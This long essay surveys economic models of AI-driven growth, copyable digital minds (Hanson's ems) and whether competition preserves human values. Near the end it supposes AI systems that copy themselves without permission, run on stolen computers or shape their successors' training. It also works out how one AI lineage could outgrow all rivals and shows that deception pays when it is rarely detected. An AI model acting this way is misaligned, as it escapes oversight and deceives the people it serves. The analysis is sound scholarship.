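| Elasticity (σ) | Gain from infinitely productive software (2% of GDP) | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work (a third of GDP) |
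|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, at which free and unlimited cognitive work would raise output by less than a fifth. But their calculation holds the amount of other work fixed. Half of all labour income now pays for cognitive work, and many of the people who do it could learn other jobs. Binder argues that if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. His reply is more convincing for factory work than for surgery, which takes years to learn.

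Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, US growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. If about 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to half a per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their work. These results rest on a rough measurement, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate which tasks machines had taken over in each decade. Halving its estimates cuts the minimum rate at which machines have been outpacing people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

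Other bottlenecks could appear even if machines can in principle do everything. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI learns from data that people and firms generate as they work, and without more capital the share of tasks left to humans shrinks more and more slowly. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the bottleneck is the cost of having people check AI's work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that large numbers of automated researchers may be hard to use in parallel. Robots are also scarce. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the supply of precision gears would currently limit production to about 500,000 a year.

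Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Binder measures steel, machines and electricity, while Jones and Tonetti measure GDP, which gives goods less weight as they become cheaper. If robots made cars almost free but haircuts still needed barbers, physical output could soar while GDP grew modestly. Physical output is the better guide to how many people or digital minds an economy can support, because they need food, energy and hardware to subsist. A forecast of modest GDP growth is therefore compatible with a very large rise in the number of minds the economy could support.

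### Current forecasts

Early estimates of AI's effect on growth were small. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. That year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much. Both estimates used the same formula with different inputs, according to the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu considered whether AI could instead speed up growth about tenfold. They weighed three ways this might happen, including the rapid expansion of an AI workforce, against nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

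AI has since become far more capable, but forecasters remain almost as divided. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasts and the general public. The median forecast in every group was annual growth of 2.5 per cent. Even if AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expect growth of only about 4 per cent by 2050. Economists gave that scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey.

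In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They regard 4 or 5 per cent as more reasonable; at 4.7 per cent, income would double in 15 years. In their view, double-digit growth requires fast automation throughout the economy, continued high spending on whatever machines produce, buyers for the output, no ruinous cyberattacks, and an explosion in technology similar to the one in AI's abilities. They have bet that US growth per head will stay below 15 per cent in every year to 2033.

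*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, gives three scenarios without assigning them probabilities. In these, US output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent higher than it would be without AI. In the last scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. The model leaves out advances in robotics and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it could understate growth.

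The next table converts these forecasts into doubling times. The last column shows how long energy use would take to equal all the sunlight reaching the Earth's surface if it grew at the same rate as output. This calculation treats national growth rates as world rates.

| Forecast or scenario | Growth per year | Years per doubling | Years to match sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, median | 2.5% | 28 | 345 |
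| The same survey, rapid AI progress | 4% | 18 | 217 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast automation, 2040 | 10% | 7 | 89 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario, 2030 | 15% | 5 | 61 |
| Binder, full automation and reinvestment | 100% | 1 | 12 |

Economic data so far cannot settle which forecast is right. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, finds a boom in data centres but only small effects on productivity. One would expect this whether AI will matter little or most of its effects are still to come.

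### Output per human and output per digital mind

If output grew by 15 per cent a year and the human population by 1 per cent, output per human would double about every five years. The gap between output and human numbers would be wider than ever, though ordinary people might not receive much of that output. On any of these forecasts, AI could make the dreamtime richer for humans, at least until growth met a physical limit.

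The same growth does not make digital workers richer, because it consists largely of building more of them. When machines do all the work, output is AK, where K is the number of machines, so output per machine is A however many there are. If land has a weight of 5 per cent in production and technology stands still, output per machine falls by about 3 per cent each time the number of machines doubles, and halves after twenty doublings, much as extra workers lowered output per head on Clark's fifty-acre farm. With steady technical progress, the number of machines eventually grows as fast as output, and output per machine stays constant.

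Research follows the same pattern. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes gains in computing efficiency as "population growth for AI labor", because they allow the same hardware to run more automated researchers. In its model, AI progress cannot keep accelerating without these efficiency gains, so the digital population has to grow for the economy to take off.

Not every machine is a mind, and the owners could choose to run fewer minds and give each of them more, but faster growth alone would not limit the number of minds. Bostrom expects that uploaded minds could copy themselves in days or less, whereas even Binder's fully automated economy takes about a year to double. Over that year, output per human would nearly double, but if digital minds doubled every week for as long as there was hardware to run them, output per mind would halve in just over a week.

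## Economic models of digital minds that can be copied

Digital minds will multiply only if someone wants the copies, pays for the computers that run them and has work for them to do. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that all three would happen once engineers could scan a brain and run it as software (an "upload", which he later called an "em"). A programmer can move a program to a new kind of computer without understanding how the program works, and Hanson thought engineers might likewise move brains to computers before they could write an equally intelligent program.

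He was not worried about ordinary population growth in the near future. He expected the economy soon to grow faster than people could have babies, so income per head would keep rising at least until raw materials or new ideas ran short. Uploads would remove this protection, because their numbers could grow as fast as factories built computers for them.

### The lawyer who agrees to copies

Hanson's example is an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. An investor offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her possessions, her job and her husband, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its wages will cover some minimum standard of living. She might agree even if the copy starts in debt for its computer and body, as long as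 it can live on what is left after the repayments.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a copy needs $10,000 a year to pay off its computer and power it. One uploaded lawyer wants each of her copies to have another $40,000 to spend, so she stops agreeing to copies when the wage falls to $50,000. A second lawyer, equally good, is content with $5,000, so investors keep copying her until the wage falls to $15,000. By then most of the other lawyers have left the trade, but there are more contract lawyers than ever because so many are copies of the second lawyer.

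Hanson's argument holds even if nearly everyone would refuse these terms, because it requires only a few willing lawyers, just enough that they cannot agree to limit their numbers and keep the wage up. Wages can fall in the same way in trades that no upload has practised, if they start high enough to repay the cost of learning. He expects slower progress in jobs that need a human body, and he thinks a large family of copies may do badly in creative work because its members think alike. In contract law, this similarity might help by making a reputation easier to build.

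Wages could stop falling because no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. They could also stop at subsistence, where any further cut in living standards would lower a worker's output so much that the worker could not afford even the reduced standard. Few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, so if the mix of values stayed the same, wages would stop falling before reaching that level. Hanson thinks the mix would change, because the uploads willing to accept the lowest wages would soon make up most of the population.

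This selection is far faster than in the models of human families. A value that reduces human parents' descendants by 1 per cent each generation takes 69 generations to become half as common relative to its rival. Here, after a single wave of lending, one lawyer has a handful of copies and the other has millions. The process needs no new traits, because people already differ enough. Copies also inherit their original's values almost perfectly, which leaves little room for the conversions that kept celibate orders going. Lenders speed up the selection by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who are the most likely to repay.

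### Values that make a lineage rich

In the long run, Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour whatever earns a lineage (an original and all her copies) the highest long-term return on its wealth. Because someone has to pay for each copy, he does not expect the eventual winners to be the uploads who most enjoy making copies.

Suppose three lineages of digital minds own 100 computers each. The first spends its profits on concerts and stays at 100. The second likes being among its own copies, so it borrows to double its size at once, but there is not enough work for all of them, and debts then shrink the lineage by 5 per cent a year. The third makes a copy only when the copy will pay for itself, and grows by 10 per cent a year. The second lineage is the largest for almost five years, and then the third overtakes it permanently.

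Uploads would therefore not become as poor as possible. They would give up what Hanson calls "frills", spending that does not contribute its share to long-term productivity, but would keep holidays that prevented exhaustion. Hansson and Stuart's model, which he cites, gives a similar result. Bostrom later asked whether leisure, and even consciousness, might be frills too.

Hanson also expects selection to favour uploads who are less troubled by the death of a copy. Suppose that a new copy has a one in ten chance of earning enough to pay for twenty more, and otherwise runs out of money and loses its computer. Many people would refuse to create someone with those prospects. An upload who regards the failed copy's end as no worse than forgetting a drunken party would accept, and on average her lineage would double its investment.

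He also expects selection to work against the desire for children, though he thinks this may be the hardest value to change. A child would bring a new perspective, but so would another adult, who costs much less and can start work at once. This desire is the human value most plainly tied to reproduction, so its decline would show that the new conditions need not preserve much of human motivation.

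### What *The Age of Em* adds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson estimates how far wages would fall. He thinks that once engineers had scanned a thousand people who compete for jobs and found a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. In the Gizmodo interview *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, he divides the wage into the cost of renting and running the hardware, a share of the cost of training, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the job. If training a lawyer costs $1 million and a million copies split the cost, each copy's share is one dollar.

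Skilled work would pay little more than unskilled work, because the ablest em could be as plentiful as any other. Hanson predicts that an economy which now hires few lawyers because they are expensive would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, in a passage Bryan Caplan quotes in his Econlib review. Caplan criticizes the book severely but accepts this part of its economics. He calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but says it "finally comes into its own" once people can copy minds like software.

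Most wages go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one human. Clans borrow and invest together and are legally liable for what their members do. Clans solve a problem Hanson raised in his 1994 article, where he wondered how lenders could trust uploads to repay. He suggested that lenders might make loans to a whole family of copies, or refuse anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted.

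Ems would work perhaps twelve hours a day, as they experience it, and spend their free time in beautiful virtual surroundings, which cost little compared with running a mind. But most of the work would be done by "spurs", copies made at the start of the working day that end or retire when it is over. A spur remembers its original's free evening but may never have one itself. A spur that works for eight hours needs a computer only for those hours, so its work costs a third as much as that of an em who also rests for sixteen.

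The cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a retired em running at a thousandth of its former speed would cost about a thousandth as much. Even if workers earned only subsistence wages, a retired em with unfashionable values could live this way for a long time, provided the em civilisation stayed stable. Ems with those values would, however, make up a shrinking share of the population.

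Humans in this economy live on their investments. They own a falling share of the world's wealth, but the value of what they own rises fast. The 1994 article describes how this could happen if people own stock in the firms that lend to uploads, and much of the uploads' wages goes to repaying those loans. Most people would then gain more from their investments than they lose in wages. People whose only asset is their ability to work would have no investment gains to offset their lost wages.

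Caplan makes two objections to this in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. He thinks it odd to call humans "marginalized" when they own so much, since nobody says that workers dominate shareholders. He also doubts that humans would keep their property for long. Ems live through millennia in one human year, so even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing that property, humans would have around a 40 per cent chance of losing it each year. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen after the em era. He expects that era to last only a year or two, so he can promise human owners very little extra dreamtime.

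### Ten days of copying

If digital minds needed no hardware, copying could make them poor within days. Suppose the number of minds doubles every day while output doubles every month. After ten days there are 1,024 times as many minds and 1.26 times as much output, so income per head has fallen about 800-fold. Workers who started at twenty times subsistence would fall to subsistence during the fifth day.

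Real copies cannot multiply like this for long, because each one needs a computer. If computers also double every month, there are only 1.26 times as many after ten days. Minds could double daily at first by taking over computers from other uses. But if they began on one suitable computer in a hundred, they would fill the rest within a week and could then multiply only as fast as factories built more computers. The same computers could run a thousand times as many minds at a thousandth of the speed, but the total work done would be the same.

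Copies would also stay at subsistence if computers were scarce. Suppose that a copy's work is worth $50 an hour and that a computer costs $1 an hour to provide. While computers are scarce, people who want to run copies bid the rent on a computer up to nearly $50 an hour, which takes almost all of a copy's wage. As factories build more computers, the rent and the wage both fall towards $1, so the copy still earns little more than its rent. The gain goes first to the owners of the computers and later to the people who buy the work.

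In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6-fold in a year, or a doubling about every five and a half months. Demand appears to be growing faster. The same series reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) also found that demand for tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. At present, the supply of chips limits the number of copies more than any reluctance to make them does.

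Caplan doubts that an em economy could double every month. Hanson bases that figure partly on how fast factories might reproduce themselves (one 3D printer can print about half of its own parts in three days) and partly on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan replies that zoning rules, scarce resources and any essential task that ems did badly would slow growth, and says he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson answers that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Binder's estimate of about a year per doubling rests on better evidence than either man's guess. Copies would still end up at subsistence at that pace, but it would take longer.

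Bostrom argues that if a government guaranteed every upload a minimum income and allowed unlimited copying, it would soon go bankrupt however fast the economy grew, because uploads could multiply faster than output. Suppose the guarantee costs a thousandth of output at first and the number of claimants doubles every week. After about ten weeks the guarantee would cost all of output, even if the economy doubled every year. In practice the claimants would run out of computers sooner, so the government would break its promise before it ran out of money. The argument applies only if the guarantee covers every copy and the government neither taxes nor limits copying.

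### Hanson's growth model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, works out what happens when machines, factories and digital workers all grow together. Output is

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ, with L = H + U.

Here A is technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. Labour, L, consists of human workers H and machine workers U, which can do the same jobs. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers become profitable, investors divide their money between machine workers and ordinary computers until both earn the same return. The return on a computer falls with its price, so wages fall too.

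Output then grows at a steady rate of

(g + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ),

where g is the growth of technology, n is the growth of the human population and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. Hanson takes α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, with g at 1 per cent and n at 1.5 per cent. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 per cent. When machines can do human work, labour's weight of 0.25 moves from the slowly growing human population to rapidly improving computers. The term αn drops out and γ rises to 0.27. The last row of the table is for a variant in which people always spend 5 per cent of output on services that only humans can provide.

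| | Growth of output | Output doubles every | Machine workers double every | Human wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years | none exist | double every 25 years |
| Machines can do every job | 45% | 18 months | 10 months | halve every 2 years |
| 5% of output from human-only jobs | 31% | 27 months | 13 months | double every 28 months |

This fall is more believable than an 800-fold fall in ten days. Income per machine worker halves every two years, but so does the price of the computer it runs on, so that income still buys the same amount of hardware. A human in the same job earns the same falling wage, but the price of food does not halve every two years. Someone whose wage started at twenty times subsistence would earn less than subsistence in under nine years. But if humans kept a fixed share of all capital, their income per head would rise almost as fast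 as output.

A small difference in tastes determines whether human wages collapse or soar. If some wealthy people insist on being served by a human, and keep spending the same share of their income on it, human wages grow with the economy, but machine workers gain nothing from this preference.

In a more gradual version, computers take over one kind of job after another. Wages can rise for a long time before they fall, because automating each job makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. Hanson gives an example in which machines go from doing a quarter of jobs to three quarters in only four years. A long record of rising wages is therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

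Hanson calls his assumptions conservative, but in his model investors can build machines instantly, machines never wear out, and computers get cheaper at the same rate forever. He also cites an extrapolation from economic history that suggested the world economy would start doubling every year or two around 2025. This has not happened, but that counts against the extrapolation more than against the model, because machines cannot yet do every job.

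### Human wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett's article for Epoch AI makes a similar argument about AI that can do all human work. With output equal to A L^a K^b, competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds:

wage = a A L^(a−1) K^b.

More workers lower wages, while more capital and better technology raise them. Suppose that labour has a weight of 0.6 in production, capital 0.35, and land and other fixed resources 0.05. If AI increases the workforce a thousandfold and capital stays the same, wages fall to about a sixteenth of their original level. If capital also increases a thousandfold, they fall by only 29 per cent.

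Wages in the near future depend on whether factories, railways and power lines can keep pace with digital workers. Barnett notes that doubling the American railway network would be a huge job, while the world's computing power doubles every few years. But AI could also help to build infrastructure and invent better technology, so he thinks wages might rise for many years before inventions become rare and shortages of land and energy push wages down.

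If land's weight in production stayed at 0.05, labour and capital would have to double about 86 times before a shortage of land reduced wages twentyfold. Long before then, at today's energy use per unit of output, the economy would need more energy than the Sun emits. Energy would presumably have become far more expensive by that point, which would bring wages down sooner.

In a human economy, deaths keep wages from staying below subsistence, but AI workers remove this floor. They would keep working for the cost of their energy, and their owners could outbid farmers for land. Barnett guesses that human wages have about a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. These figures are his personal judgements and do not come from his equations.

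Barnett accepts the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, so AI systems or their owners will gain from trading with them. But he points out that the wage could still be tiny. If a machine that costs $1 an hour can write 1,000 letters in that time, nobody needs to pay a human more than a tenth of a cent per letter.

Critics of Barnett's article also object that AI is a form of capital, like the power loom or the shipping container. These inventions destroyed many jobs, but wages rose because people still had to operate the machines and cheaper goods led to new industries. This objection is a good one if AI does only some jobs, but it fails if AI can also do every new job, as Barnett assumes. Other critics find it absurd that people would starve amid the abundance AI would create, but Barnett does not predict this, because people could live on dividends,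 welfare or charity.

*Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay from Forethought, which researches advanced AI, distinguishes wages from labour's share of income. In standard models, full automation drives that share towards zero, but wages may still rise. If output grows a hundredfold while labour's share falls from 60 to 3 per cent, wages rise fivefold. The essay compares human workers to Italians, who earn much less in total than the rest of the world but more than they would without foreign trade.

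Even labour's share could rise if people value some goods because humans produce them, such as concerts. Forethought gives an example in which machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services at most one:

satisfaction = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)).

Each person has one unit of human services. When machines provide one unit of goods per person, people spend 9 per cent of their budget on human services. The share rises to about half at five units and 99 per cent at ten, because people then have nearly all the machine goods they could want.

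Forethought nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero eventually. Land and historical artefacts will stay scarce too, and people may keep buying more weapons or lawyers to beat their rivals. Concerts take up time that the audience could spend on better entertainment, so people might refuse even free tickets, and wages could then fall to zero. The essay also imagines a utilitarian who has satisfied all her own wants and spends her fortune on creating happy artificial minds. Her demand for new minds would never run out. Such altruism would use up slack as surely as a lineage's desire to multiply.

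### Minds that firms own

Hanson's growth model gives the same wages whether machine workers are property or free agents in debt, because investors must recover the cost of the machine either way. But ownership affects which values spread. In the 1994 example, the lawyer, unlike an owned mind, can refuse to be copied, so the lowest wage she will accept affects how many copies of her exist.

Caplan thinks most ems would in effect be slaves. Humans would decide which brains to copy, and most humans would not regard the copies as human. An employer normally cannot be sure how hard someone can work, but an em's owner could find out by threatening a few dozen copies with death, and then demand the same performance from the rest. In *Robin's Turing Test* he adds that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend money frightening them. He therefore expects ems to be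 copied from humble workaholics with little personality, which would make most of Hanson's picture of em society wrong.

Hanson replies in *The Future of Slavery* that owners historically used close control and pain mainly for simple work, such as rowing, mining and picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs often had more discretion and kept part of their earnings. He expects most em jobs to be complex, and thinks indebted ems would work at least as well as enslaved ones. Slavery would also earn owners little when wages barely exceed the cost of hardware. A reader of the post comments that if an em earned 0.1 per cent more than it cost to run, spending that 0.1 per cent on a guard would use up the whole profit.

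Hanson's history is less reliable than his economics. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, calls some of Hanson's statements wrong and others open to dispute. For instance, Hanson says that slaves were about 10 per cent of the population in the American South, but in 1860 they were about a third of the population of the slave states.

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson says he cannot see how the docility of ems would affect fast population growth or low wages. He is right, but docility matters a great deal for which values survive. Selection favors patience and good investment among free lineages that keep their earnings, while among slaves who keep nothing it favors whatever their owners want.

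Current AI systems are much closer to Caplan's case. They own nothing, and a firm can start another copy whenever a customer will pay more than the computing time costs. Firms would copy a system that disliked its work just as often as one that enjoyed it, unless the dislike made its work worse. The wage a system would accept does not matter, so only the cost of hardware sets a floor on the price of its work.

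Who gets the surplus depends on what is scarce. When chips are scarce, much of it goes to the companies that make or own them. Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. When chips are plentiful and several developers offer similar systems, competition passes most of the gain to customers. A developer whose system has no close rival can keep more of the gain.

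Owners' demand can preserve values that would ruin a free agent. Pugs would not last long in the wild, but they are numerous because people like them. Similarly, suppose an AI system checks its answers carefully, which makes it 5 per cent more expensive to run. If customers notice and pay 10 per cent more, its owner will run more copies. If they cannot tell the difference, a rival that only sounds careful will replace it. So the customers' values, and their ability to judge what they are buying, matter more than the system's own values.

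The system's own values would matter again if it could influence the training of its successors, keep money or copy itself without permission. It would then be in much the same position as Hanson's uploads. If it ran on stolen computers, it would have an advantage over them because, unlike the lawyer's copies, it would not have to earn enough to repay lenders.

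## Arguments over which values competition preserves

If digital minds earn no more than they cost to run, they can keep only the habits that pay for themselves or cost nothing. People disagree about how much of human life those habits would include. Hanson expects his hard-working ems to be reasonably happy, whereas Bostrom warns in *The Future of Human Evolution* that competition could remove everything people value, including consciousness.

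Bostrom does not predict this outcome. He argues against a view he calls Panglossian, that evolution will go on producing better forms of life because it has done so until now. He thinks the past record is weak evidence for that view. Suppose life died out on 999 of every 1,000 planets before anyone evolved who could think about the question. Thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on a long history of progress, as people on Earth do.

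### Minds without experience and work without play

In Bostrom's first scenario, uploads gradually outsource their mental abilities. An upload might rent an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to write her letters, and finally an executive module that reads her goals and manages her affairs. Each step saves money. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more and spread. An upload who insists on doing her own sums, as a hobbyist might knit her own cardigans, slowly loses ground to uploads who don't.

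Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only modules trading with one another. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society". It could contain enormous wealth and systems more intricate than any brain, with nobody to enjoy them. He compares such systems to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for human beings. He does not object to silicon minds, provided they are conscious.

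The scenario requires specialised modules to be more efficient than whole minds, and they may not be. An arithmetic module might have to fit the language module, and both might have to fit the executive module, so that the most efficient arrangement is a set of modules about as complete as a person. Bostrom sees no strong reason to count on this. Human abilities may occur together only because brains cannot copy skills from one another or exchange signals at high speed, and software can do both. The scenario also requires that useful work be possible without consciousness, and nobody knows whether it is.

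The workers in his second scenario are still conscious, but they have lost humour, games, love, dancing, philosophy and most other things that people do for their own sake. People have a taste for these things because it helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not keep helping. The most competitive life might consist of endless dull work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

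Hanson may be right that competition would not make minds unhappy, but most of the activities on Bostrom's list could still disappear. If cheerful minds make fewer mistakes, selection will keep them cheerful even at subsistence. But in *The Age of Em*, most of the work is done by spurs, copies that last for one working day. A spur could be in a good mood for its whole life without ever dancing, falling in love or raising a child.

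Bostrom also describes two ways that minds that keep their hobbies could lose. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without shrinking in number but make up an ever smaller share of the population, like Hanson's retired ems. Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals would be using matter and energy that could have supported better lives. Someone who cares mainly that such lives continue somewhere will find it much less troubling.

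The losses could begin before any rival has won. Bostrom suggests that a state may cut back on worthwhile activities if it expects more single-minded competitors to overtake it.

### Whether costly display would save art and humour

Much human behaviour that looks useless existed long before modern wealth. Biologists explain some of it as display. Only a healthy peacock can carry the burden of its tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of health. Jokes and poems may similarly reveal a quick mind. If digital minds also need to impress one another, art and humour might help them compete.

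Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that competition will preserve displays worth having. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying need no mates. There may also be ways to prove one's qualities that use fewer resources. A bank deciding on a loan relies more on an applicant's accounts than on an expensive watch, and a digital mind could let an auditor inspect it directly. Finally, the displays that survive need not be valuable. Chiefs at a potlatch destroyed valuable goods, and gang members prove their toughness through violence. Bostrom says future displays might be beautiful, like the nightingale's song, or unappealing, like the toad's croak.

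The point about auditors is the most damaging, because an audit could replace any display that only conveys information. But an audit could not replace a comedian whose audience wants to laugh, so humour would survive as a product, like the careful answers that customers of an AI system may pay extra for. It would survive only while the people or minds with money to spend still enjoy it.

### Alexander's four brakes on competition

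Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes the loss of values as one case of a more general problem. He takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for whatever keeps people in arrangements they all hate. In what he calls a multipolar trap, competitors can gain an advantage by giving up something they value. Those who give it up prosper, and the others must follow or fail. Once everyone has given it up, nobody has an advantage and the thing they valued is gone.

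In one of his examples, a few rats live on an island with so much food that they spend their days making art. They multiply until the island can feed no more. A sect then abandons art to spend more time looking for food, and fewer of its young die. After enough generations, no rat makes art. In another example, 1,000 fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month. If they all pollute, none makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month, so if everyone installed one, each farm would earn $700. But a filter saves its owner only $1, so each owner is $299 better off without one, whatever the others do.

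Alexander gives four reasons why such traps have not already destroyed everything people care about. He expects technology to weaken most of them.

| Brake on competition | How it works now | How technology could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | People can afford art and still survive | Copied minds multiply until they use up the surplus |
| Physical limits | Exhausted workers produce less, and pregnancy takes nine months | Machines need no sleep, and copying is almost instant |
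| The need to please people | Firms need customers and willing workers, and politicians need votes | Robots replace workers, who then have no money to spend as customers |
| Coordination | Laws, unions and customs punish those who break ranks | Some technologies make rules unenforceable, and a superintelligent AI could overpower everyone else |

The first brake on competition is Hanson's dreamtime, which Alexander compares to a whale carcass on the sea floor. The first animals to find the carcass have more food than they could want, until faster breeders arrive and finish it.

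He acknowledges that technology can help people coordinate by letting them find one another and organise online. It can also make agreements easier to enforce. For example, if a cheap sensor could show which farm was polluting the lake, the owners could fine anyone who switched off a filter. His claim is about technology in the long run, after AI has replaced both workers and customers, so two centuries in which technology mostly made life better do not refute it.

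His rat example also assumes that art takes time away from finding food. But a rat could sing while it forages, and a farmer can carve during the idle weeks of winter, without getting any less food.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post, replies that people escape many of these traps because they deal with one another repeatedly, form unions and cartels, and care at least a little about others. It suggests that treating people as 95 per cent selfish, instead of completely selfish, would be enough. That is too optimistic for the fish farms. An owner who counted other people's profits at 5 per cent of their value would see about $51 of harm in polluting, $1 to himself and $50 to the other 999 owners, and would still save $300. He would have to count their profits at about 30 per cent to keep his filter on. Repeated dealings deter polluters more effectively. If everyone threatens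 to switch off their filters as soon as anyone else does, a polluter gains $299 in the first month and loses $700 in every month after that. But the threat fails if nobody can tell who is polluting.

Alexander also imagines a country in which everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who refuses or complains. Everyone obeys because they fear everyone else. Nintil answers that somebody would complain at the family dinner table, where nobody expects to be killed by a relative, and that dissent would spread from family to family. This is a good answer for human beings, but it relies on an affection between relatives that the country's rules did not create, so it would not apply to minds that lacked such affection.

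### Values that competition may have created

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that affection and many other human values are products of Malthusian competition. Animals that help one another can defeat loners, so selection favoured friendship and love. Curiosity and play help animals learn by exploring. Anger makes people punish cheats. Envy makes them resist anyone who becomes too powerful, which helps keep things roughly fair. Many other mammals show some of these drives. Human cultures then developed more abstract ideals, such as honour, justice and charity, which help large groups cooperate.

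Millidge doubts that competition would make all minds alike. Plankton live in one of the most competitive and uniform environments on Earth, yet no single kind has displaced all the others. A cell that uses more energy to grow faster has less left for defence, so different kinds specialise. Each kind also creates opportunities for others, such as those that feed on it. When one kind becomes very common, anything that can exploit its weaknesses does well, which limits its success (frequency-dependent selection).

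The diversity of plankton counts against the idea that competition always ends with one perfectly efficient type. But plankton have no values, as Millidge concedes, so their diversity does not show that kindness would survive, and minds might specialise as much as plankton do without any of them being artists.

He also has a low opinion of slack. There are many more ways to depart from a successful way of life than to improve it, so he expects populations without selection to drift towards strange behaviour that they may not value themselves. This resembles Hanson's later worry about cultural drift. His view is hard to reconcile with Alexander's example of imaginary animals, which evolved eyes only because weak competition let them survive two useless intermediate steps.

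Competition and slack may also have produced different kinds of generosity. The devout testators whose English wills Clark studied left nearly everything to relatives, which fits Millidge's account well. Large gifts to strangers who can never repay them look more like something wealth made possible, even if the capacity for sympathy is much older.

### Whether AI systems would meet Millidge's conditions

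Millidge thinks competition leads to cooperation when agents have roughly equal power, can gain from trade, meet repeatedly, remember past behaviour, communicate well and can catch cheats. They must also lack the computing power to work out every consequence of their actions. AI systems would meet some of these conditions better than people do, and others worse.

**Comparable power.** An agent that is stronger than any other, but weaker than all the others combined, still has reason to behave well because the others can unite against it. AI systems can be copied, which could quickly change this balance. Suppose one family of AI systems starts with 10 per cent of all computing power and doubles its hardware every month, while the rest double theirs every two months. It will match all of them combined in a little over six months. The others would have to notice the danger and agree on a response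 before then. Real growth would depend on the supply of chips, which a few companies already dominate.

**Gains from trade.** Humans want many different things, so most pairs of people have something to trade. An AI that wanted only paperclips, the standard example of an arbitrary goal, would have less to offer one that wanted only staplers. But both could save resources by dividing the steel instead of fighting over it. A reader of the talk suggested that the two AIs might merge into a single system that pursued both goals in proportion to their bargaining power; they would then have cooperated without developing anything like friendship.

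**Repeated dealings and detection.** Suppose two agents trade, and after every deal there is a 90 per cent chance of another. If both are honest, each earns 3 per deal. An agent that cheats an honest partner earns 5, but once the partner notices, both cheat from then on and each earn 1 per deal.

| Situation | Average total from honesty | Average total from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| There is only one deal | 3 | 5 |
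| Deals continue, and the partner notices at once | 30 | 14 |
| Deals continue, and the partner notices one deception in five | 30 | 24 |
| Deals continue, and the partner notices one deception in twenty | 30 | 38 |

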